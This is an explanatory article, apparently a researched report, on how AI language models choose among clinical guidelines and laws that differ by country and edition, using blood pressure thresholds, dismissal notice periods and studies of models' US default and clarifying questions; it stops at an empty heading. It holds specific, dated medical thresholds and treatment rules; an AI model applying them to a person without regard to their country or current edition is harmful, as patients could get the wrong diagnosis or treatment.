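# Which authority an AI model should follow when official standards differ by country and edition

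## Why official standards differ between countries and editions

An official standard, such as a clinical guideline, statute or electrical code, is a rule or recommendation issued by a government, professional society or standards organisation. The organisation that publishes and revises a standard is its issuing body, and the country, state or locality whose rules apply to a case is the jurisdiction. People now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, many questions that these standards govern. These questions often have several officially correct answers, because countries disagree and issuing bodies revise their standards every few years.

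Suppose a healthy 45-year-old has an average clinic blood pressure of 134/84 millimetres of mercury, where 134 is the systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and 84 is the diastolic (between beats). Their estimated risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years is low, say 3%. Do they have high blood pressure, and should they take drugs for it?

In the United States, a systolic reading of 130–139 or a diastolic reading of 80–89 is stage 1 hypertension (high blood pressure). This definition comes from a joint guideline that the American Heart Association (AHA) and the American College of Cardiology (ACC) issued in August 2025, as summarized in the ACC's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025). The ACC's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) says doctors should start drugs in a low-risk adult if three to six months of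 lifestyle changes fail to bring the pressure below 130/80.

In Europe the same person does not have hypertension. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) kept the definition at 140/90 and placed readings like 134/84 in a new category, "elevated" blood pressure, for which it recommends drugs only for people at higher risk. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) also uses a threshold of 140/90 in the clinic, and asks for an average of at least 135/85 on a home or wearable monitor before a doctor confirms the diagnosis. Our 45-year-old would get advice on healthy living and another measurement within five years.

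European and English guidelines agree on when to diagnose high blood pressure but set different targets for treating it. The European Society of Cardiology recommends a systolic pressure of 120–129 for most treated patients, close to the American goal of below 130/80, while NICE sets a target of below 140/90 for most people under 80. A treated patient at 134/84 meets the English target but not the European or American one.

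### Who issues standards, and how far they bind

Clinical guidelines come from professional societies, government health bodies and international organisations. In law, legislatures pass statutes, agencies write regulations under them, and courts interpret both. Private bodies write much of the detail in safety standards. The National Fire Protection Association, an American non-profit, publishes the National Electrical Code, and the International Electrotechnical Commission in Geneva publishes standards that many countries adopt with their own changes.

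The law requires people to follow a binding rule, such as a speed limit or a licensing requirement. An advisory guideline is a recommendation without legal force, though courts, insurers and employers may still rely on it. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) write in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* that under American negligence law, following a guideline may give a doctor a defence against a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not malpractice in itself.

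Whether a guideline is binding depends on the country. *Patient Blood Management*, a systematic review of guidance on avoiding unnecessary transfusions, found that guidelines written with a health ministry's involvement set a mandatory national standard in Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Mexico and Romania. In Canada, Spain, South Africa and the United States, professional societies influence practice in this area but have no formal legal authority.

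Safety standards are typically consensus standards. A committee of experts or interested parties (manufacturers, installers, inspectors, insurers) agrees on a text under a set procedure, usually with public comment and a vote. The text gains legal force only when a government writes it into law. Governments do so at different times and with local amendments, so two neighbouring American states may enforce different editions of the same electrical code.

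### Why bodies with the same evidence disagree

The fullest comparison of blood pressure guidelines suggests that countries can set different standards even when their committees consider the same studies. *Variation in hypertension clinical practice guidelines* (Philip, Beaney and colleagues, 2021) compared 48 guidelines from 45 countries and territories, published between 2010 and May 2020. Of the 46 that gave a number for diagnosis, 44 used 140/90. Egypt used 150/95, and the 2017 edition of the American guideline used 130/80. The American committee had lowered its threshold partly because of SPRINT, a large American trial of intensive blood pressure treatment that reported in 2015. Of the 27 guidelines published from 2016 onwards, 14 discussed SPRINT, but only the American one changed its threshold in response.

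The sample is now six years old and covers only documents in English, but it does show that the American definition is unusual. If a model applies that definition to everybody, few of the other issuing bodies in the sample would have endorsed its answer.

The American and European committees reached different recommendations from the same trial. SPRINT lowered average systolic pressure to about 121 in one group, compared with 136 in the other. The group with lower pressure had fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths, but more kidney injury and dangerously low pressure. *The “Lower Is Better” Debate in Hypertension Management* (Vijaykumar, 2026) argues that the American committee gave most weight to the benefit across the whole population, and the European one to the harm among frail patients. SPRINT's method of measurement also left room for doubt, because staff often left patients alone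 with an automatic device, which can read 5 to 10 points lower than an ordinary measurement with a nurse in the room. Vijaykumar infers the committees' reasoning from their documents, and the members might describe it differently, but the account fits their recommendations.

The guidelines also differ in how they estimate baseline risk, the chance of illness before any treatment. The American guideline uses a calculator called PREVENT and sets its threshold for higher risk at 7.5% over ten years. The European one uses SCORE2 and sets the threshold at 10%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because PREVENT includes heart failure among the outcomes it predicts, whereas SCORE2 covers heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. SCORE2 also has separate versions for four European regions, so the same person can get a different percentage in a different region.

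Official standards can differ because only some committees consider cost. NICE weighs a treatment's cost against its health benefit, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one is a year of life in full health). It recently raised its limit for new medicines to £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year, but has not so far extended the increase to its clinical guidelines. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which grades screening tests and other preventive care, says it does not consider cost when it assigns a grade (USPSTF, 2025). Bodies within the same country can also differ on whether to consider cost. *New horizons in clinical practice guidelines for use with older people* gives the example of osteoporosis in the United Kingdom, where one expert group judges drugs on effectiveness and safety while NICE also applies a cost-effectiveness threshold.

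Cost is a more pressing concern for poorer countries. Of the eight guidelines from low-income countries that Philip and colleagues examined, five recommended a diuretic first. At British prices, a pack of a common diuretic cost £0.33, against £5.09 for losartan, a drug from a newer class. Guidelines from richer countries more often let the doctor choose among several classes.

Sometimes a recommendation would be useless abroad because the drug is not on sale there. *Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections in Women* describes a vaccine, MV140, that doctors use widely in Europe but North American regulators have not approved, and a preventive drug, methenamine hippurate, that German patients cannot get. Local antibiotic resistance, equipment and hospital organisation also shape national advice. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac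 and colleagues, 2026) compares the first scan after a suspected stroke. American protocols favour CT, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give clot-dissolving drugs. French and Korean protocols favour early MRI, which shows more about the cause and likely outcome. Each choice is coordinated with staffing, machines and treatment times, so a doctor who switches scans disrupts the rest of the patient's care.

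A committee's procedure can determine whether it makes a recommendation at all. On urinary infections, the WikiGuidelines Group makes recommendations only where high-quality prospective studies support them, while the European and American urology societies use expert opinion where such studies are lacking. A doctor may therefore find a recommendation from the urology societies but none from WikiGuidelines, even though all of them have the same studies.

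Even modest differences in criteria can put many patients in different risk categories. The *NEITHER study* applied the NICE and European urology guidelines to the same 158 people with bladder cancer that had not reached the muscle and was not high-risk. The two guidelines classified 63 of them (40%) differently, mainly because they weigh tumour size, number, recurrence and age differently.

### Why old and new editions circulate together

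Committees work slowly. The US Preventive Services Task Force publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final recommendation. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* puts the whole process at one to two years, while Third Way, a Washington think tank, puts the average at three. Third Way adds that the panel aims to update each recommendation every five years but does not always do so.

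The 2025 American blood pressure guideline replaced the 2017 edition. The categories stayed the same, so both editions classify our 45-year-old as having stage 1 hypertension. Under the 2017 edition, a low-risk adult could remain at 134/84 without drugs, but the 2025 edition recommends drugs if lifestyle changes fail. An answer based on the old edition would still get the diagnosis right, so the error in treatment would be hard to spot. Advice that its issuing body has since replaced, such as the 2017 treatment recommendation, is called superseded guidance.

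Some guidelines don't have distinct editions. NICE revises its hypertension guideline in parts and prints a year after each recommendation. The rules for confirming a diagnosis date mostly from 2019 and much of the dietary advice from 2004, while the line about healthy living for people just under the threshold was added in February 2026. A citation to "the 2019 NICE guideline" therefore describes only part of the document in use. NICE's *Update information* explains that a plain year marks the last review of the evidence, and that the wording may have changed since then without changing the meaning.

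Standards can also differ because organisations that used to issue them jointly start publishing separately. According to *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, the European Society of Cardiology and the European Society of Hypertension wrote joint guidelines from 2003 to 2018, then published separate ones in 2024 and 2023 respectively. The 2024 guidelines did not replace the 2023 ones, because they came from a different organisation.

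Old text also stays in use for more mundane reasons. Many organisations have no formal process for deciding that a guideline is out of date, according to *A Computational Method for Systematic Comparison of Clinical Practice Guidelines*. Hospitals and regions write their own protocols from national documents and may not update them when the national text changes. In the Netherlands, *Practice variation in induction of labor* found that several national guidelines were out of date and that regional protocols did not always take up the evidence in them. But an old edition can still be the one in force, meaning the version that applies to a given case on a given date. *Divergent Blood Pressure Thresholds in Hypertensive Disorders of Pregnancy*, for example, counts a World Health Organization guideline from 2011 among those still in active use.

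### How a language model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well how a text continues. Further training on examples and ratings teaches it to answer questions. When a model answers from training alone, it produces the wording its weights make likely, without looking anything up. The weights don't store each guideline as a separate document labeled with its country and date.

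The training text includes guidelines, but also news, textbooks and commentary that can change their wording. Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026) wrote a commentary on the 2025 American guideline for an audience of European kidney specialists. They call drug treatment of low-risk patients "reasonable", while the American College of Cardiology calls it "recommended", and American guidelines use those two words for different strengths of advice. The mix of sources also matters. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite a figure of 93% English text for earlier GPT models, and add that American sources dominate medical writing in English. Companies keep the training data of current models confidential, so their proportions are unknown.

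The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in spring 2025 cannot have been trained on the American guideline published that August, so from training alone it can give only the 2017 advice.

Developers and users can get around the cutoff by adding text, called a supplied document, to the question. A search tool may fetch web pages, a user may attach a PDF, or a hospital's application may insert the local protocol. The model's weights don't change, and it draws on both the supplied document and what it learned in training. Kaul and Khurshid describe one medical system that searches only for clinical guidelines when it drafts a treatment plan. A supplied document may still come from the wrong country or be an edition that its issuing body has replaced.

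On the way from "my blood pressure is 134/84, do I need tablets?" to an answer, a model settles five things, some of them only by default:

1. Jurisdiction: which country's rules this person needs, when the question gives no country.
2. Rule: what the issuing body there recommends for a low-risk adult, whether the model recalls it or finds it.
3. Edition: which version applies on the day.
4. Ranking: which authority to follow where several cover the same case, as the two European societies do for blood pressure and as federal agencies and medical societies in the United States do for vaccines.
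5. Disclosure: whether to tell the person that a doctor in another country could correctly give a different answer.

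## Working out which country's rules the user needs

The user needs the rules of the jurisdiction that governs the case, and the user may well be somewhere else. A woman in Toronto who asks about her father's pension in Italy needs Italian rules, even if the software has correctly located her in Canada.

Courts face the same problem when a dispute has links to more than one country, and they settle it with choice-of-law rules. For employment in the European Union, the starting point is the law of the country where the employee usually works. Under the Rome I Regulation, which the United Kingdom kept in amended form after Brexit, employer and employee may choose a different law in the contract, but the employee keeps any protection that is compulsory in that country. A temporary posting abroad doesn't change the country where the employee usually works, but during the posting EU rules on posted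 workers give the employee the host country's core terms, such as pay, working hours and leave.

Suppose an engineer lives in Strasbourg, commutes to a job in Germany, and has a contract under Irish law. She asks an AI model in French, from a French network address, how much notice her employer must give her. Irish law governs the contract, but the notice can't be shorter than German law requires. French law doesn't apply, even though her language and location both suggest France.

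The test for which country's rules apply varies by subject. Courts almost everywhere decide who owns a house by the law of the place where it stands. A commercial contract usually follows the law the parties named in it. Clinical guidelines have no choice-of-law rules, but in practice doctors follow the guidelines of the health system they work in. A 45-year-old with a blood pressure of 134/84 who moves from Boston to Manchester would therefore no longer be classed as having hypertension.

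Which country's rules a traveller needs depends on the topic. An American on a two-week holiday in Paris drives under French traffic law but must still file a US tax return. If she has a stroke there, she will get the scan that French hospitals prefer.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, point out that immigrants, international students and the children of migrants often ask in the language they find most comfortable, whichever country's rules they need. Some need two countries' rules at once, such as those for a pension earned in the old country and a tenancy in the new one.

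### What a question gives away

Most messages contain some evidence about the country, even when the user never names it. The strengths in this table are rough judgements.

| Cue | Example | Strength | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated place | "I work in Dublin" | Nearly decisive, if it is the place that governs | Low: the user chose to mention it |
| Named institution or form | HMRC, a W-2 | Very strong | Low |
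| Currency | £, "dollars" | Strong for £, weak for "dollars" | Low |
| Units | Glucose in mmol/L, weight in stone | Moderate: usually leaves a group of countries | Low |
| Drug names | Paracetamol, acetaminophen | Moderate: usually leaves a group of countries | Low for the country, though the drug reveals something about health |
| Spelling | "organisation" | Weak: shows where someone learned to write | Low |
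| Language | Japanese, Spanish | Strong for Japanese, weak for Spanish or English, misleading for many migrants | Low, though it can hint at ethnic origin |
| Account or network location | Billing address, IP address | Fairly strong for where the user is, weaker for which rules govern | Moderate to high: the user didn't offer it for this purpose |
| Stored memory | An earlier chat about a lease in Lyon | Strong if recent, misleading after a move | High: the company must keep personal details |

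Using cues in the message intrudes little on the user's privacy, because the user has already sent them. Using network location or stored memory intrudes more, and these sources mainly show where the user is or used to be. For the engineer in Strasbourg, a precise network address would only make the model more confident in the wrong country.

### Turning cues into a probability

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine a starting guess with new evidence. Write *j* for a jurisdiction and *c* for the cues in the message. Then:

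P(*j* given *c*) = P(*c* given *j*) × P(*j*) ÷ the sum of P(*c* given *k*) × P(*k*) over every jurisdiction *k*

P(*j*) is the prior, the share of all such questions, whatever their cues, that jurisdiction *j* governs. P(*c* given *j*) is the chance of seeing those cues in a question that *j* governs. A language model doesn't normally do this calculation, but the formula shows what a good guess would take into account.

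A user writes in English, "My employer is letting me go after four years. How much notice do I get?" The legal minimum is four weeks in the United Kingdom, three for most workers in Australia, and two in Ireland. In the United States, federal law requires no notice for an individual dismissal. The user then adds, "I'm on £2,900 a month." The percentages below are made up for illustration.

| Governing jurisdiction | Before the pounds | Chance that such a user mentions pay in pounds | After the pounds |
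|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| United Kingdom | 20% | 20% | 95.0% |
| Elsewhere | 25% | 0.4% | 2.4% |

For the United Kingdom, 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040. The same product is 0.0011 for the United States and 0.0010 for everywhere else, so the British share of the total is 0.040 ÷ 0.0421, or 95%. Without the few characters that mention pounds, the best single guess would have been the United States.

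Multiplying the odds separately for each new cue is valid only if the cues are independent once the jurisdiction is fixed, and they rarely are. Suppose a message contains "organisation" and "favour", and each spelling is five times as common in British questions as in American ones. Considering only those two countries, and starting from odds of 20 to 55 for the United Kingdom against the United States, one British spelling raises the probability of the United Kingdom to 65%. If the model treats the second spelling as independent evidence, the figure rises to 90%. But someone who writes "organisation" will almost certainly write "favour" as well, so the true figure is still close to 65%. The correct calculation multiplies by the chance of the second cue given both the jurisdiction and the first cue, which here is nearly the same for both countries.

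Cues about a user's country are most misleading when they all come from the user's past. A British nurse who has moved to Sydney may use British spelling, drug names and slang, and have years of stored chats about life in Leeds. These cues agree because they all come from her time in Britain, but she now needs Australian employment law.

### Assuming, asking or answering for several countries

A probability doesn't settle what to do. The model can answer for the likeliest country, ask the user, or answer for several countries at once, and the best choice depends on the harm each error would do. The expected loss of a response *a* is the loss it would cause in each jurisdiction, weighted by the probability of that jurisdiction:

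Expected loss of *a* = the sum of P(*j* given *c*) × L(*a*, *j*) over every jurisdiction *j*

For the dismissal question, suppose that a wrong-country answer has a penalty of 20 points if it doesn't name its country and 6 if it does, because the user can then spot the mistake. Asking the user which country applies has a penalty of 2 points for the time and patience it takes. Answering for two countries has a penalty of 1 point for the extra reading, and a correct answer has none. These numbers are also illustrative.

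| Response | Expected loss before the pounds | Expected loss after the pounds |
|---|---|---|
| US rules, country unstated | 9.0 | 19.5 |
| UK rules, country unstated | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Rules of the likeliest country, country stated | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| US and UK rules, both labelled | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Ask first | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Before the user mentions pounds, asking which country's rules they need is slightly better than the other options. After that, the model should answer for the United Kingdom and say that it is doing so. Stating the country takes only a few words and helps in both columns.

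With these losses, a model that answers without naming the country it has assumed should ask whenever its confidence in its best guess is below 90%. Counting the spelling evidence twice would have raised its confidence just above that threshold. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a mistake might make the user miss the deadline for a legal claim, and the losses from error are ten times as large, the model should ask even after the reference to pounds has brought its confidence to 95%.

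Several research groups have proposed rules of this kind for AI assistants. In *Value of Information (2026)*, the assistant asks a question only if the expected benefit of acting after the user's reply exceeds the expected benefit of acting now by more than the burden of asking. *Act or Clarify? (2026)* frames the same choice in terms of expected regret. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) developed a working method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The system then simulates the user's likely reply to a question, estimates how much the reply would improve its next action, and asks the question if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

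One way their method differs from simpler ones is that it values a question by how much the reply would improve the response, rather than by how much uncertainty it would remove. Our low-risk 45-year-old hasn't said where they live, so a model might be quite unsure whether they are in England or elsewhere in Europe. Finding out wouldn't change the treatment, because the English and European guidelines both advise against tablets, but it does matter whether the person is in the United States.

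The method also allows for a user who corrects the assistant. When corrections were easy, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often brought no benefit over answering and waiting for a correction. But a user can only correct an error they notice, and somebody told "you are owed four weeks" cannot tell that the figure is British. This is the main reason to give the labelled answer a lower loss in the table.

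### What models assume when nobody names a country

Wang and Suresh tested the assumption. They wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every country name, statute and agency. They gave each prompt in English and in Chinese to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese developers. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a company gives a model before the user's message. They used no system prompt in one condition, told the model to be helpful, direct and concise in another, and told it to give a single best answer in the third.

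That made 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model wrote each answer, labelled each one by the country whose rules it mainly used, or as comparing several countries, generic, or off topic. A second annotator also labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83%.

The table shows how often the answers used the rules of the country people might associate with the language. The first two rows combine Wang and Suresh's figures for American and Chinese developers, weighted by number of models.

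| System prompt | English input: US rules | Chinese input: Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 51% |
| Helpful, direct, concise | 25% | 45% |
| One answer only | 74.5% | 53.3% |

When the models were not required to give one answer, they mostly responded to English prompts by comparing countries or staying general. When they were, the share of answers using US rules tripled. Chinese prompts already produced Chinese rules about half the time, and requiring one answer barely changed that, since most of the other answers stayed generic. A company that wants short, definite replies may therefore expose a US default that was much less visible before. Merely asking for concise answers had little effect.

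All seven models used US rules more often for English prompts than for Chinese ones, so the developer's nationality doesn't explain the difference. When forced to choose, the Chinese developers' models used US rules for 81% of English prompts, compared with 70% for the American developers' models. The American developers' models used US rules for fewer than 1% of Chinese prompts. Someone in California who asks them a question in Chinese without mentioning their location would almost never get an answer based on American law.

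In every model tested, input language was associated with a large difference in the rules a user received, but the experiment doesn't show that language caused the difference. The translations may have carried national associations of their own, and companies may add hidden instructions that depend on the user's language. The error rates also don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the prompts are bare noun phrases, and a real person asking about unemployment insurance would usually mention a currency, an employer or an agency. The labels have no separate category for answers that ask which country the user means, so the results don't show how often the models asked.

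The rate is lower for real questions. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) put real English queries to three commercial models and found an unprompted American slant in about 9% of answers. Many of those queries, such as which foods are high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere, so the rate for questions about law or benefits could be much higher.

#### Countries that share a language

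A user writing in English could be in Britain or New Zealand. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, which tests which places models favour within a language and whether American answers also appear in other languages. It has 44 questions in 12 languages, on facts such as the emergency phone number and the legal drinking age, with 2,156 answers for 49 places. The researchers tested 32 models.

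To measure American influence on the answers, the researchers took the share of responses in the other 11 languages that included the American answer and subtracted the share expected by coincidence. (The drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so an answer of 21 in Indonesian doesn't show American influence.) On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, against an expected 26%. The difference ranged from about zero for one model to 42 percentage points for another.

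Wang and Suresh found that American rules almost disappeared in Chinese, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and Suresh recorded the main country of each answer, whereas LocQA counts every response that presents the American answer as valid, even if it also gives the correct local one. Giving both was the most common kind of American answer, at 17.5% of responses. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5%, as when a model asked in French about the signing of the constitution gave the date of the American one. A reader who gets an unnecessary American figure beside the local one is much better off than one who gets only the American figure.

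Mor-Lan and colleagues also report that the American pull was weakest for questions about law, at 5 points. This is little reassurance, because their law category holds just three questions, on jaywalking, paid holidays and pepper spray. The drinking age, parental leave and the minimum driving age are also matters of law, but they fall under "State and Country", the category with the strongest pull, at 30 points.

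For each language, researchers compared how often each place's answers appeared with how often they would appear if the model treated all places alike. In English, the United States came up too often, and Australia, New Zealand and South Africa too seldom. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina came up too often, and the places that came up too seldom included Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. In French, the model favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Places with more speakers scored higher, but with diminishing returns. Ten times as many speakers added only about 0.19 to a score on which 1 is neutral. Population explained roughly 40% of the variation.

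By the expected-loss formula, a model that must name one country and knows nothing else should pick the most likely one. More English questions probably come from Americans than from New Zealanders, so the model would choose the United States over New Zealand. Applied to every conversation, this rule gives New Zealanders the wrong answer each time they ask, and the average loss stays low only because they are few. This concentration of errors on people from small countries is a good reason to look for further cues before relying on the prior.

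#### What earlier chats add

Sometimes an old conversation contains a clue to the user's country. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants can use such clues. In one case, the user asks which of "our" banks has the best interest rates, and the only clue is an earlier chat about speaking on a panel of technology leaders from Bengaluru.

On questions that depended on the user's location, four models' answers fitted the user's country about 10% of the time without chat history, 83% with the relevant chat, and 99.7% when the researchers stated the location. Without history, the models could not have known the country, so the 10% shows how seldom their default happened to fit the countries in the test. Most of those answers assumed a Western setting instead of asking for the country or saying it was unknown.

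The 83% depends on finding the right chat. Memory systems usually search for old conversations that resemble the new question, and a chat about a conference panel doesn't resemble a question about savings. On a hard set of questions about location, age and religion, a standard search put the relevant chat among its top ten results less than 1% of the time. Okite and colleagues chose the chats that least resembled the question, so real histories should be easier to search. A saved country setting would avoid the search, but it goes out of date when the user moves, and it doesn't help the woman asking about her father's Italian pension.

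### Whether to ask first

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location when a question depends on it and the user hasn't given one. The case for asking is strong in law and public benefits. The user can usually reply in a word, and newcomers are most at risk from a wrong guess because they know the local system least and are least likely to notice the error.

They also give the main objection to asking, which is that frequent questions make a conversation tiresome and can be hardest for the same newcomers, who may not know the official terms. When a question would be too much, they suggest a short warning about which country the answer covers.

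Models have tended to ask for clarification too rarely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia-style questions, 575 of them ambiguous, some because they left out the country. When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5%. The models date from the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 generations, and newer ones may ask more. But the gap suggests that these models failed to ask more out of habit than inability. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards confident answers over clarifying questions.

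More reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model work out what a user needs. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as they spent more effort on a problem. Their method, which weighs the value of each question, satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences in a test of household tasks, against 44% for a model trained to clarify, with roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a version that always asked. Language models played the users, so the test is weak evidence of how many questions people would tolerate.

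Evidence from human users is mixed on whether clarifying questions are a burden. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL (2026)* describes a small study in which healthcare professionals questioned a medical database through a chatbot. The chatbot asked for clarification after about a quarter of users' free-form questions. Of 42 such exchanges, 40 ended successfully, 36 of them after a single round.

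*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday choices such as earbuds or a flat. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Those people were slightly more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7) and rated the effort of replying at only 2.8 out of 7.

People who had answered the assistant's questions then spent less time reading its response, 55 seconds against 81 for the others. They accepted more good responses unchanged, but also more responses with a planted mistake (52% against 39%). They were especially likely to accept a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about. Zheng and colleagues didn't test questions about law or location, but the risk easily extends to them. Someone who has just told a chatbot that they work in Ireland may assume that the notice period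 in its reply is Irish.

One question seems to burden the user little, and the stronger reason to limit questions is that asking can make people less careful. A model should still ask when the rules differ, the stakes are high and the cues are weak. In most other cases, it can answer for the most likely country and name it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction (2026)* explores another option, training assistants to stay within the effort each user chooses to put in.

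If the model does ask, it should ask "Which country do you work in, and does your contract name a governing law?" rather than "Where are you?", which would lead the engineer in Strasbourg to name the wrong country.

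## Applying local medical and legal rules once the country is known

Suppose our 45-year-old with a blood pressure of 134/84 tells the model that they live in Leeds. Leeds is in England, so the NICE guideline applies, and under it the person doesn't have hypertension. The model can still go wrong. It may give the American threshold because it lacks the English one or fails to retrieve it. It may give the English threshold but credit it to the wrong document. Or it may use English vocabulary, such as "see your GP" and "NHS", but apply the American threshold and diagnose stage 1 hypertension.

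A user is least likely to notice that last mistake, because everything around the number looks local. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes it in Google's Gemini models. A model might propose a "999 transfer" or Hartmann's solution, the British name for a common intravenous fluid, while applying criteria more typical of the United States.

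An AI model could cite the local risk calculator and still apply another country's treatment rule. American guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for adults aged 40–75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their calculated risk of heart disease and stroke. NICE advises doctors to calculate that risk with a British tool, QRISK3, and to offer a statin routinely if it is 10% or higher. For a 46-year-old woman with diabetes and a risk of 4.5%, an answer could mention QRISK3 and report the 4.5%, but still follow the American rule and recommend a statin.

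Local rules sometimes differ in method as well as in cut-offs. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, give the example of osteoporosis. American guidance combines bone density with FRAX, a fracture-risk tool with about ten variables. German-speaking countries use a tool that considers bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables. A model that has learned only FRAX can't reach the answer for those countries by changing a cut-off.

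### Conflicting guidelines on brain scans

Bazerbachi and colleagues tested whether models follow a foreign guideline when told to. Two neuroradiologists in Lille wrote 30 fictional cases in which an American medical society and one elsewhere disagree about whether to scan a patient, which scan to use, or when or how to do it. They used guidelines from 18 societies in the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Europe as a whole. The team gave the cases to OpenAI's GPT-o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

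Each model gave the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases when no guideline was named. Translating the cases into French made little difference. GPT-o3 then gave the American recommendation in 26 cases and DeepSeek R1 in 25. Mistral Large, made by a French company, gave it in 24 when answering in French.

The prompts didn't name a country, so the American answer wasn't necessarily wrong. Some of the competing guidelines were British or Canadian, and a question in French is no reason to prefer British or Canadian guidelines. The researchers also chose cases on which guidelines conflict, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how common American advice is in ordinary practice.

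They then told the models which guideline to use, asking about each case once with the American guideline and once with the competing one. The table shows how many answers followed the named guideline, out of 30 for American guidelines and 30 for the others.

| What the model received | GPT-o3: US / other | Mistral Large: US / other | DeepSeek R1: US / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the guideline | 23 / 11 | 24 / 9 | 26 / 9 |
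| Name, with web search | 27 / 24 | 25 / 19 | 24 / 15 |
| Name, with the guideline attached as a PDF | 30 / 27 | 28 / 24 | 28 / 26 |

Given only a name, the models followed American guidelines in 76.7–86.7% of cases and the others in 30.0–36.7%. Web search helped GPT-o3 most. Attaching the guideline helped all three, and brought overall accuracy to 95.0% for GPT-o3, 90.0% for DeepSeek R1 and 86.7% for Mistral Large. (The paper's abstract puts all three above 90%, which doesn't match its own results.)

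The models probably failed mainly because they had not learned the foreign guidelines. Naming the guideline left about two-thirds of the answers wrong, while attaching its text corrected most of them. If the models had learned the foreign guidelines and merely favoured American ones, naming the guideline should also have corrected most answers. Even with the text attached, the models got 10–20% of the foreign cases wrong, because they either misread the file or misapplied it.

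The researchers ran the search and attachment tests on the companies' chat websites but sent the other prompts through a programming interface. Any hidden instructions on the websites could also account for part of the improvement.

On questions like these, identifying the country more accurately helps little. A model that identifies the right country 95% of the time, and then states that country's rule correctly 37% of the time, is right about 35% of the time. Telling it the country would raise that figure only to 37%.

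Specialised medical training didn't solve the problem either. The researchers later tested MedGemma 1.5, a medical model Google released in January 2026. In English, with no guideline named, it gave the American recommendation in 19 cases and the competing one in none. With a guideline named, it followed 15 of the 30 American guidelines and one of the 30 others. MedGemma is less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek R1, so its poor results may have more to do with size than with medical training.

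### Results from newer models

The three general models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and later models do better on some tests of local medicine. Two studies of colorectal cancer allow a rough comparison.

In April 2025, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues submitted the same 54 cases to ChatGPT-4.5 from within Canada, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom (*Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, 2025). The prompts named no medical society. The advice fully matched local guidelines or practice in 50% of cases in Canada, 63% in Italy, 41% in Romania and 56% in the United Kingdom, and most of the remaining answers were partly right. Asking in Italian or Romanian instead of English made almost no difference. The ranking of countries means little, because Italy and Romania have no detailed national guidelines for some of the cases, and local surgeons judged those answers by usual practice.

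Eight months later, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested GPT-5.2 on 59 recommendations from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. They wrote a case for each and asked the model what current guidelines advise, without naming the society. The model's advice matched the European recommendation in 54 cases. But they hadn't specifically selected recommendations that conflict with American ones, so a model that followed American guidelines throughout might also have scored well.

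GPT-5.2 was worse at conveying how firm each recommendation was. Of the 15 recommendations that the society had graded as weak, the model worded only five with suitable caution. When the prompt asked it to consider the strength of the recommendation and the evidence, the number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56 out of 59. A recommendation's strength is part of the local rule, since one country may firmly recommend a drug that another recommends only as an option.

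The newest models still fall short on tests built around local differences. Gemini models scored on average 11.1 percentage points lower on international versions of cases than on American versions, even when Bergamaschi and colleagues told them the region. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 health consultations to Japanese drugs, emergency numbers and guidelines, and tested 18 models on them. Criteria specific to Japan remained one of the models' main weaknesses.

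### Recognising a recommendation without naming its source

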